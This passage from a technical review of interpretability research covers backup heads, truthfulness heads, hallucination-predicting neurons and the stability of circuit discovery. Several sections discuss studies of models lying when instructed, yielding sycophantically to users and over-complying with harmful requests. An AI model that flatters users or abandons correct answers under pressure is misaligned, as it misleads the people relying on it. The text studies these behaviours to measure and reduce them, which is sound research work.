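The name mover heads in GPT-2 small have the best-known backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that zeroing all three name movers reduced the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless component in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much more effect the ablation has when the name movers are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing,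 this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage at a similar depth, the score fell to 0.40.

To check that the highest-ranked heads made up for the loss, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze those heads at their normal outputs. The preference for the correct name then fell sharply. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had found that most of the backups they examined were no more important after the name movers were removed than before. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in corrupted activations and measured only the difference between the two names, whereas Gong and colleagues used zeroing and measured changes across all tokens.

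Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. They used a task close to truthfulness, in which four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged factual statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. This strongly supports the idea that a few neurons matter, but the core neuron in Llama-3-8B also promotes words such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". It may therefore control the choice of verdict word more than the model's judgement of the facts.

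The researchers then varied the dose $\lambda$ in the core and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. Within the normal range of activations, the contribution followed an approximately straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.4$. The component contributes −0.3 when the core is intact and +0.1 when the core carries no information about truth. An experimenter who only removed the core's signal would see a rise of 0.4 and might conclude that a backup had switched on. But a backup's contribution should stay flat until the core's signal is weak enough. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted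 those at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair in this task needs no special response to damage. It doesn't show that all self-repair works this way, because the researchers tested a single task at one token position and chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. In the example above, the component also goes from opposing the answer to supporting it, and the final +0.1 of support comes from information that reaches it by another route.

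Measuring a component's effect in the intact model helps to separate the two explanations. A dormant backup has almost no effect there, while a counterweight like the one in the example makes the correct answer less likely. The difference matters for truthfulness because a backup supplies the answer when the first head fails, whereas a counterweight may only make the first head look less important than it is.

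### A worked test for a truthfulness head

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, come close to a good design on a different task. They selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using strings of symbols, then tested them on English reports, where the model had to judge whether more reports supported one state than another. Zeroing the heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points from 77.2%, while zeroing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by 0.8 points. Zeroing can lower a score just by disrupting the model, so they also patched in averages from prompts with the opposite balance of evidence, which should move the answer in a predictable direction. In a separate check on the symbol strings, they compared eight replacement methods.

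A similar test for a proposed set of truthfulness heads, $H$, could have five steps:

1. Select the heads on half of the questions and test them on the other half, keeping questions about the same misconception together. Use answer pairs without obvious surface cues, and make A and B correct equally often.
2. Confirm that the hook removes only the intended heads. Then measure the average fall in $\log p(\text{true}) - \log p(\text{false})$, and record the combined probability of the two answers.
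3. Draw many control sets with the same number of heads in each layer and a similar $c_\ell$, and ablate each of them as a group.
4. Repeat the measurements on an unrelated task in the same format, such as asking which of two words, A or B, appears in a sentence. The model should do this well, with room to get worse.
5. Run everything with at least two replacement values, for example the average output and outputs from randomly chosen questions.

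The two tasks need a common scale. If $L_T(H)$ is the average fall on the truthfulness task, one option is to compare it with the falls for the control sets $R$:

$$z_T(H) = \frac{L_T(H) - \mathrm{mean}_R\, L_T(R)}{\mathrm{sd}_R\, L_T(R)}$$

and to calculate $z_U$ for the unrelated task in the same way. Suppose ablating $H$ costs 0.60 nats on truthfulness, and the controls cost 0.10 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10, so $z_T$ is 5. On the unrelated task, $H$ costs 0.15 and the controls cost 0.05 with the same standard deviation, so $z_U$ is 1. The researcher then calculates $z_T - z_U$ for every control set. If none of 999 sets reaches 4, the estimated probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 1,000.

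This comparison needs enough controls. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer, so a single head has only seven possible controls in its own layer, and the probability can't fall below 1 in 8. A researcher testing one head would have to include heads from neighbouring layers as controls.

The table lists the main patterns that could result.

| Result of ablating the selected heads | Most likely meaning |
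|---|---|
| Truthfulness falls far more than with the controls, under both replacements, and the unrelated task barely suffers | The model relies on these heads to favour true answers on prompts like these |
| Both tasks suffer far more than with the controls | The heads support something that both tasks need, such as choosing a letter |
| Truthfulness falls, but about as much as with the controls | Other heads at this depth with similar output matter about equally |
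| The fall is large with zero but small with the other replacements | Zero itself did most of the damage |
| The fall is large with resampled outputs but small with the average | Information from the wrong question misleads the model, though it can manage without the heads' normal information |
| Both answers lose probability, but the difference between them stays the same | The model has become less able to reply in the required format |
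| The true answer loses ground on questions the model got right and gains on those it got wrong | The heads strengthen whichever answer the model already prefers |
| The true answer gains ground on most questions | The heads favour false answers, or weaken other components that favour true ones |
| Little changes | The model doesn't need the heads on these prompts, or other components make up for them |

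If ablating $H$ changes little, the researcher can ablate other heads with and without also ablating $H$, as Gong and colleagues do, and look for heads whose effect is larger when $H$ is ablated too. The researcher can also freeze later components at their normal outputs, which can show what the heads in $H$ contribute when nothing downstream responds to the ablation. If neither test reveals an effect, the heads in $H$ probably matter little on those prompts.

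The unrelated task is also necessary when an ablation makes a model more honest. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), Huan and colleagues reduced instructed lying by zeroing a few heads. One of their prompts tells the model to answer "Who is Jeff Bezos?" with something made up. Zeroing heads that help the model follow any unusual instruction could produce the same result. To check, a researcher could ablate the same heads while telling the model to answer in French or in rhyme. If the model failed to follow those instructions too, the ablation would have made it worse at following instructions in general, and the extra honesty would be a side effect.

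## Whether the same neurons matter for other questions and domains

A set of components could pass a test like this on general-knowledge questions but have no effect on questions about law or medicine. *H-Neurons* is a useful case because two other groups have retested its claims. In that December 2025 paper, Gao, Chen and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating. They also argue that these neurons make the model too willing to go along with the user.

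### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model to each TriviaQA question and kept only the questions it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so the results were unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. They also dropped questions the model declined to answer, which left 1,000 questions of each kind. They then had GPT-4o mark the tokens that state the answer, such as "Canberra" in "The capital is Canberra".

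They scored each neuron by its share of what its feed-forward block writes. Neuron $j$ adds $s_j v_j$ to the residual stream, so at token $t$ its contribution score, which they call CETT, is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|s_{j,t}\,v_j\|}{\left\|\sum_k s_{k,t}\,v_k\right\|}$$

A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to a block output of length 10 scores 0.02. Each neuron gets one average score over the answer tokens and another over the rest of the response. Calculating the score involves no intervention, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of causal efficacy. It measures the size of the vector a neuron adds, so a neuron that pushes towards "Canberra" can have the same score as one that pushes equally hard towards "Sydney".

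The scores are the inputs to a classifier, which estimates the probability of a hallucination as $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, where $x$ lists the scores of all the neurons and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The label $y$ is 1 only for the answer tokens of wrong responses. It is 0 for the answer tokens of correct responses and for all other tokens, so that the classifier doesn't select neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. The last term, an L1 penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, which contribute more during wrong answers, are the H-Neurons.

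The constant $\lambda$ controls how many neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues chose it to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed. The second criterion favours neurons whose suppression does not lower TriviaQA performance, so good performance on TriviaQA after suppression is not independent evidence about what the neurons do.

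The table shows how accurately the classifier detected hallucinations. In each cell, the first figure is for the H-Neurons and the second for a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and NonExist asks about things the researchers invented.

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
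|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
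| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-Neurons did better than randomly chosen neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B has only about nine H-Neurons, yet a classifier that used them and was trained only on trivia still classified 66% of cases correctly on biomedical questions. However, the random control is easy to beat because it chooses neurons without using the labels. The comparison shows that the H-Neurons carry information about errors, but other neurons might carry just as much.

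The filtering also creates a possible confound. The model got each training question either always right or always wrong, so the training data never includes both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A neuron that responds to obscure names would predict errors well even if it played no part in producing them. The questions that Gao and colleagues discarded, which the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, could be used to distinguish such neurons from ones that help produce errors.

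### The over-compliance reading

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the model complied when it shouldn't. They used four benchmarks. The first contains questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers. The second measures whether the model adopts a made-up fact from a passage in the prompt. The third follows the model's correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The fourth measures how often the model complies with harmful requests.

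Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four benchmarks. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so tripling the activations would add about 5 or 6 points. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the rise was not steady. Sycophancy first increased and then declined, perhaps because large factors push activations outside their normal range.

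Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this reading, a model hallucinates when it supplies the answer the user expects instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The idea is appealing because it connects several failures that researchers usually study separately.

The evidence for this claim comes entirely from the scaling experiments. The classifier didn't compare complying with declining, because every response in its training set gave an answer. Gao and colleagues also don't describe a control in which they scaled random neurons, which matters when the average effects are this small. The passage benchmark is hard to interpret as well, since a model that answers from the text it was given may just be doing the task.

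Gao and colleagues also found that the classifiers, trained on instruction-tuned models, predicted errors well above chance in the corresponding base models. Base models are trained only to continue text, not to please users. They argue that predicting the next token already rewards fluent guesses, so the tendency could begin before instruction tuning. But the result is equally consistent with the neurons responding to unfamiliar subjects.

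Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, whose results Pandey cites, that truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the model changed its answer to match a user's stated belief. If factual errors and giving in to users shared an internal signal for falsehood, one might expect the probes to detect both, so this result makes such a signal less likely. It doesn't rule out a shared signal for compliance.

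Small sets of neurons can affect whether a model gives in when challenged. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) selected neurons for sycophancy itself and challenged models that had first answered correctly. Ablating 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B reduced the share of abandoned answers from 36.7% to zero on 30 questions. In a 4-billion-parameter model, ablating 50 reduced it from 60% to 16.7%. Checking whether these are the same neurons that predict errors on TriviaQA would directly test the over-compliance reading.

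### Six domains and five models

The original detection tests used only questions with short factual answers. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (April 2026) tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on a wider range of six domains: TriviaQA, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, everyday moral judgements and security flaws in computer code. In each domain they trained an L1 classifier to predict wrong answers, then tested it on all six.

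They report AUROC, which Pandey also used to score probes. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The average was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and the gap was between 0.160 and 0.294 in every model. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
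| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But the domains also differ in answer format, since general questions require free text while the financial, moral and code tasks require a choice between two or three categories. Calling a wrong sentiment label a hallucination also uses the word loosely. The contribution score isn't quite the same either, because they multiply a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector without dividing by the block's total output.

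Answer format could explain the best transfer in the table, between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both tasks involve structured reasoning, but law and science are also the only two tasks with four or five answer options. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, changing only the format of a word task changed which heads mattered.

Some classifiers did much worse than guessing in a new domain. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such cases as neurons that predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. Both tasks have two possible answers, so there may be a simpler cause. If a model answers "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morals, a neuron that is active whenever the model answers "yes" would predict errors on code and correct answers on morals. The 0.210 score also comes from only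 66 moral questions, and transfer from code to moral questions averaged 0.508 over the five models.

Probes on the residual stream show a similar pattern. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions but poorly to or from biology and mathematics. With an L1 penalty, the probes for TriviaQA and another factual set shared over 30% of their dimensions, while most pairs of probes shared less than 15%.

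Two domains may share a signal even if a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. The probe may rely mostly on a strong signal specific to its training domain and give little weight to a weaker one present in every domain. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains together, including sycophantic lying, and it worked about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

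However, they had trained that probe on examples from every domain on which they tested it. When Azizian and colleagues left the target dataset out of the training mixture, performance dropped substantially. When they included all seven datasets, the joint probe did about as well as the sum of the separate probes. A joint probe may therefore combine several dataset-specific signals instead of finding one that the datasets share. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility for their own result, because steering Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for true answers, while steering along the domain-specific directions strengthened it on average.

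### Why a sparse classifier's choice is unstable

The second retest, from September 2026, examines the selection method. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a version trained for medicine. Their classifiers selected between 2 and 10 of the 348,160 feed-forward neurons. In Gemma, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, so errors could again be predicted from a few neurons.

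An L1 penalty has a well-known weakness when its inputs are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have identical scores and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. It could use weights of 2 and 0 or of 1 and 1:

$$|2|+|0| = |1|+|1| = 2, \qquad 2^2+0^2 = 4 > 1^2+1^2 = 2$$

When two neurons carry the same information, the L1 penalty is the same whether the classifier splits the weight between them or puts it all on one. A slight difference in the training data can then decide which neuron gets all the weight, so an L1 classifier can return a short list even when many neurons carry the same information. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, favours splitting the weight.

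Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for claims of this kind, and three test for this problem within a single dataset. The first counts how many selected neurons have an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons did.

For the second, they repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the training set. The average Jaccard similarity between the resulting sets of neurons was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. Jaccard similarity is the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number in either, so two sets of ten neurons with a similarity of 0.47 have about six in common. The results of circuit studies can also vary when researchers resample or reword their prompts.

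The third diagnostic refits the classifier with an L2 penalty and selects the neurons with the largest weights, keeping the original number. The new set included only 1 of the 10 original neurons for TriviaQA, 2 of 8 for BioASQ, and none of 4 for NQ-Open.

Vaddi and Vaddi also asked the models to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The average AUROC within a domain rose slightly, from 0.783 to 0.806, but the classifiers selected different neurons. For general questions, the number selected fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi argue that step-by-step reasoning reorganises the signal across neurons. This may be right, but some of the change would probably have occurred anyway, because refitting a classifier on the same data with a different random seed also changed which neurons it selected, with an average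 Jaccard similarity of only 0.467.

Cavus and colleagues also compared the neuron sets across datasets and found little overlap. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Four is far more than two random draws from 348,160 neurons would produce, but random draws are a weak baseline because many neurons do almost nothing on any short factual question. One neuron in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ.

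The classifiers transferred better than the overlap between their neurons would suggest. The one trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ, despite sharing no neurons with the BioASQ classifier. Different neurons must therefore carry overlapping information about errors, as expected if each list is a sample from a larger group of correlated neurons. But the NQ-Open classifier's accuracy on BioASQ was only 54%, averaged across right and wrong answers. It ranked the answers well, but the cut-off it had learned didn't suit the new dataset.

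Some selection methods cope better with correlated neurons. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for neurons behind errors in the references that Qwen2.5-32B writes from memory. They combined the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, refitted the classifier on 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold. The method makes the list of neurons more reproducible, but it can miss information that many neurons share. For example, if three interchangeable neurons are each selected in a third of the fits, none of them meets the threshold.

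Using this method, Chen and colleagues found between 30 and 224 neurons for each of five citation fields: title, author, year, venue and DOI (the code that identifies a publication). Probes trained on the residual stream to detect errors in one field scored 0.81 to 0.92 on that field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Signals of error can therefore differ even between parts of a single reference.

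### Removing the neurons

If H-Neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should make wrong answers less common. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this on 200 new questions per domain in three of their models. Zeroing the neurons they had selected for a domain raised the rate of wrong answers there by only 0.19 percentage points ($p = 0.316$). The effect on other domains was 0.01 points, and tripling the neurons' activations also made no significant difference.

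They conclude that the neurons are good indicators of hallucination but too few to control it. Their measure counts only final answers, so it could miss changes in probability like those Huang found in GPT-2. They also warn elsewhere in the paper that suppressing neurons chosen in one domain might increase hallucination in another, but they saw no such increase when they tried it.

Cavus and colleagues did find a significant effect, but in an unexpected direction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

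| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| Zero the H-Neurons | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Zero random neurons from the same layers | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| Double the H-Neurons | 49.0 | 46.7 |

Removing nine supposed hallucination neurons from Gemma made it less accurate. Cavus and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the neurons causally control hallucination. The drop does suggest that the neurons affect the output, but removing neurons that produce errors should make a model more accurate. The drop has at least four possible explanations.

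Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, so the neurons may do some general work that a change in either direction disrupts. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4 points lost with the H-Neurons. The difference is only one point, and the reported significance test ($p < 0.001$) compares H-Neuron suppression with the unmodified model, not with the random neurons. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check other abilities and so can't rule out general damage.

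Alternatively, the model may have started to decline more questions. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as incorrect, so accuracy can fall while the model becomes more truthful. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 wrongly. After suppression, it responds "I don't know" to ten of them, three it would have got right and seven it would have got wrong. Accuracy falls from 50% to 47%, but false answers fall from 50 to 43. This outcome would support the over-compliance reading, whereas general damage would not. Reporting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would show which one occurred.

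The selection rule might also be responsible. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, while Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight. Neurons with negative weights contribute more during correct answers, so if the nine included any, removing them could well lower accuracy. Cavus and colleagues also used a fixed penalty instead of choosing one that preserved performance on TriviaQA.

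A neuron can be more active during errors because it helps with difficult questions. It might contribute most when the model has only a weak memory of the answer. Many of those answers would still be wrong, but more would be wrong without the neuron.

In the study of citations, suppression did improve some answers. When Chen and colleagues zeroed each field's neurons, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.8% on titles and from 17.5% to 23.7% on authors. Accuracy barely changed on DOIs, and it fell by 2.0 points on years and 6.1 points on venues. The effects were not very specific to each field, since zeroing the title neurons raised accuracy on years by 6 points, whereas zeroing the year neurons lowered it.

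These figures come from about 100 references per condition, so 6 points is about six references. Random ablation lowered title accuracy by 16.4 points, which is surprisingly large for at most 224 of 1.8 million neurons and makes the control look unreliable. Suppressing the selected neurons did better than random ablation on four of the five fields ($p = 0.062$). With only five fields, the lowest possible p-value was $0.031$.

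### Predicting an error, causing it and being its only location

These results look contradictory if one asks whether hallucination neurons exist, but the experiments changed different neurons and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Models tested | Neurons suppressed | Outcome | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H-Neurons* | Six, 4 to 70 billion parameters | 1 to 35 per 100,000 | Unwarranted compliance | Generally falls |
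| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three, 3 to 8 billion | Under 0.1%, chosen per domain | Wrong answers in six domains | No significant change |
| Cavus and colleagues | Two, 4 billion | 9 and 7 | Correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong | Accuracy falls by 2.4 and 0.9 points |
| Chen and colleagues | One, 32 billion | 30 to 224, chosen per field | Correct parts of a reference | From +6.5 to −6.1 points |

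Suppressing the neurons could make a model less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure without changing its first answer to any TriviaQA question. Gao and colleagues would then find an improvement, while Vaddi and Vaddi would find none. The sets of neurons also differ in size, even for the same model and dataset. The proportion that Gao and colleagues report implies a set of about 35 neurons for Gemma-3-4B, whereas Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine.

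There is strong evidence that a few neurons can predict errors on short factual questions. Gao and colleagues found this on three datasets, and Cavus and colleagues found it on the same three. In both studies, classifiers trained on trivia also worked on biomedical questions, so a change of subject alone need not prevent transfer. The evidence is weak for tasks that also differ in format, and most of Vaddi and Vaddi's comparisons changed subject and format together.

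It is much less certain that the neurons cause errors. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names can predict a wrong answer without affecting it. Similarly, Tiwari and colleagues found features that changed a truth probe's score more than the model's behaviour. The causal claim would require suppression to reduce false answers by more than a matched control does, without an equal loss of correct ones. None of these experiments shows this for general factual questions. The causal evidence on this point is better for Li and colleagues' truth neurons, because ablating them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on two benchmarks not used to select them, though always in a multiple-choice format.

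The evidence least supports the claim that these neurons are the only location of the error signal. Other neurons can predict errors too, and a new sample of the same data yields a partly different list. But predicting errors is different from affecting the answer. Two neurons with correlated activations can have very different output vectors, so one might affect the answer while the other does nothing. Cavus and colleagues suggest using neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones as controls, but haven't yet done so. If zeroing the correlated neurons had the same effect as zeroing the originals, the two groups would be interchangeable. If it had no effect, the classifier would have found neurons that matter causally, even though the correlated neurons carry much the same information.

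## How far component rankings change when prompts are resampled or reworded

A hallucination classifier selects partly different neurons when researchers resample its training data. Rankings by causal effect can change in the same way. A researcher who ranks attention heads by their effect on answers like "Canberra" estimates each head's effect across all such prompts from a finite sample, so another sample might give a different top ten.

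### Questions, wordings and corrupted prompts

A component ranking can change when the researcher draws new questions, rewords them or uses another kind of corrupted prompt. Changing the kind of corrupted prompt changes the quantity being estimated, so more data won't make the old and new rankings agree. Questions and wordings are more like samples, and averaging over more of them reduces the error.

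Suppose a researcher measures one head's effect on question $q$ in template $t$, a fixed wording with a slot for the question:

$$e_{tq} = \mu + a_t + b_q$$

Here $\mu$ is the population effect, $a_t$ is the shift due to the template and $b_q$ is the shift due to the question. If these shifts have standard deviations $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_Q$, and the researcher spreads $N$ different questions evenly over $T$ templates, the standard error of the average is

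$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N}}$$

Suppose a component's measured effect has a standard deviation of $\sigma_T = 0.1$ across templates and $\sigma_Q = 0.4$ across questions. Testing one hundred questions in one template gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.0016} = 0.108$ for the mean effect. With a single template, the error stays above 0.1 however many questions are added. Testing twenty different questions in each of five templates takes the same number of runs and reduces the error to $\sqrt{0.002 + 0.0016} = 0.060$. Reusing the same twenty questions in all five templates gives 0.100, because the sample has fewer distinct questions.

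For one hundred questions in one template, the usual standard error formula gives $0.4/\sqrt{100} = 0.04$, well under half the true error, because every measurement contains the same $a_t$. Resampling the questions also underestimates the error because it leaves $a_t$ unchanged.

Errors of this size can change a ranking. If two heads' true effects differ by 0.10 and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, a researcher will rank them in the wrong order about 26% of the time with one template and 12% with five.

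### Attribution patching and EAP-IG

Many studies of stability look for circuits, sets of components and connections that carry out one behaviour. The connections, or edges, are numerous. GPT-2 small has 32,491, and by Méloux and colleagues' count, exact patching takes two forward passes per edge for every pair of prompts. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a slope:

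$$e_M(x,x') \approx \big(M(x) - M(x')\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_M Y(x)$$

If a neuron's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the output rises by 0.1 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.2. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to edges by multiplying the change in one component's output by the slope at the receiving component's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all edges.

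The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one. EAP-IG relaxes this assumption with integrated gradients. Li and colleagues' version for truth neurons moved a neuron's activation from its baseline, but the usual version of EAP-IG moves the whole input in $K$ equal steps from the corrupted prompt's token embeddings to the clean prompt's. If $a^k$ is an activation at step $k$ and $x^k$ is the input there, the score is

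$$\big(a^K - a^0\big)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial Y(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that this gives every slope the same weight, even if the activation moves a lot in some steps and hardly at all in others. Their method, CEAP, weights each slope by the movement in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial Y(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

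In an example adapted from their proof, an activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the slope is 1, 0 and 1. Its real contribution is $1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3$, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, and gets 10/9. A second activation moves by 1 in each step with a constant slope of 1/3. It contributes 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation above the second, although the first contributes less.

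Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's score always ranks components correctly when their contributions are additive. The proof doesn't cover the interactions that later nonlinear layers create, so CEAP can still misrank components in a real transformer.

### What happens when researchers resample the prompts

Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of EAP's estimates across prompts often exceeds their mean. The exact effects vary much less, so the approximation itself adds a lot of noise. The researchers then measured how this variation affects circuits found with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement and completing a plausible end year.

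The researchers changed the prompts in three ways: drawing 100 bootstrap samples from one dataset, generating new datasets and rewording the prompts. They didn't reword the agreement prompts, so the table's second column of results averages only the five combinations of model and task that have figures for all three changes. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

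| Change to the prompts | Jaccard similarity, all combinations | Jaccard similarity, same five combinations | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 |

The order of the rows is odd, because two new datasets should differ from each other at least as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size from one dataset. The experiments probably differed in some other way, so the rows don't establish that rewording matters less than sampling. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, circuits from bootstrap samples failed to match the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Circuits that miss so much of the model's behaviour may be unstable for that reason alone.

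Stability also depends on the task. In GPT-2 small, every bootstrap sample gave the same circuit for subject-verb agreement. For the year task in Llama-3.2-1B, the average similarity was only 0.42. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations with bootstrap figures, only agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard.

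The researcher's choice of method can affect the circuit as much as the data does. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, ablating with average activations gave a circuit of 28 edges. Ablating with activations from the corrupted prompt gave 16 edges, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.571 to the first circuit. Since $16/28 = 0.571$, the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, so a moderate Jaccard similarity can reflect a difference in size rather than a conflict over which edges belong. Also combining scores across prompts with the median instead of the sum gave ten edges, only three of which were among the original 28.

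Some edges stay in the circuit under nearly all such changes. Across 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, 464 edges appeared at least once and seven appeared in more than 80%. The analyses consistently show that most edges don't matter and a few do, but their results vary for the edges in between, as one would expect when a cut-off is applied to noisy scores.

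A better estimator removes some of the variation caused by resampling prompts. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. They weren't consistently better at reproducing the models' behaviour, so the gain is mainly in repeatability.

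### Extreme scores on single prompts

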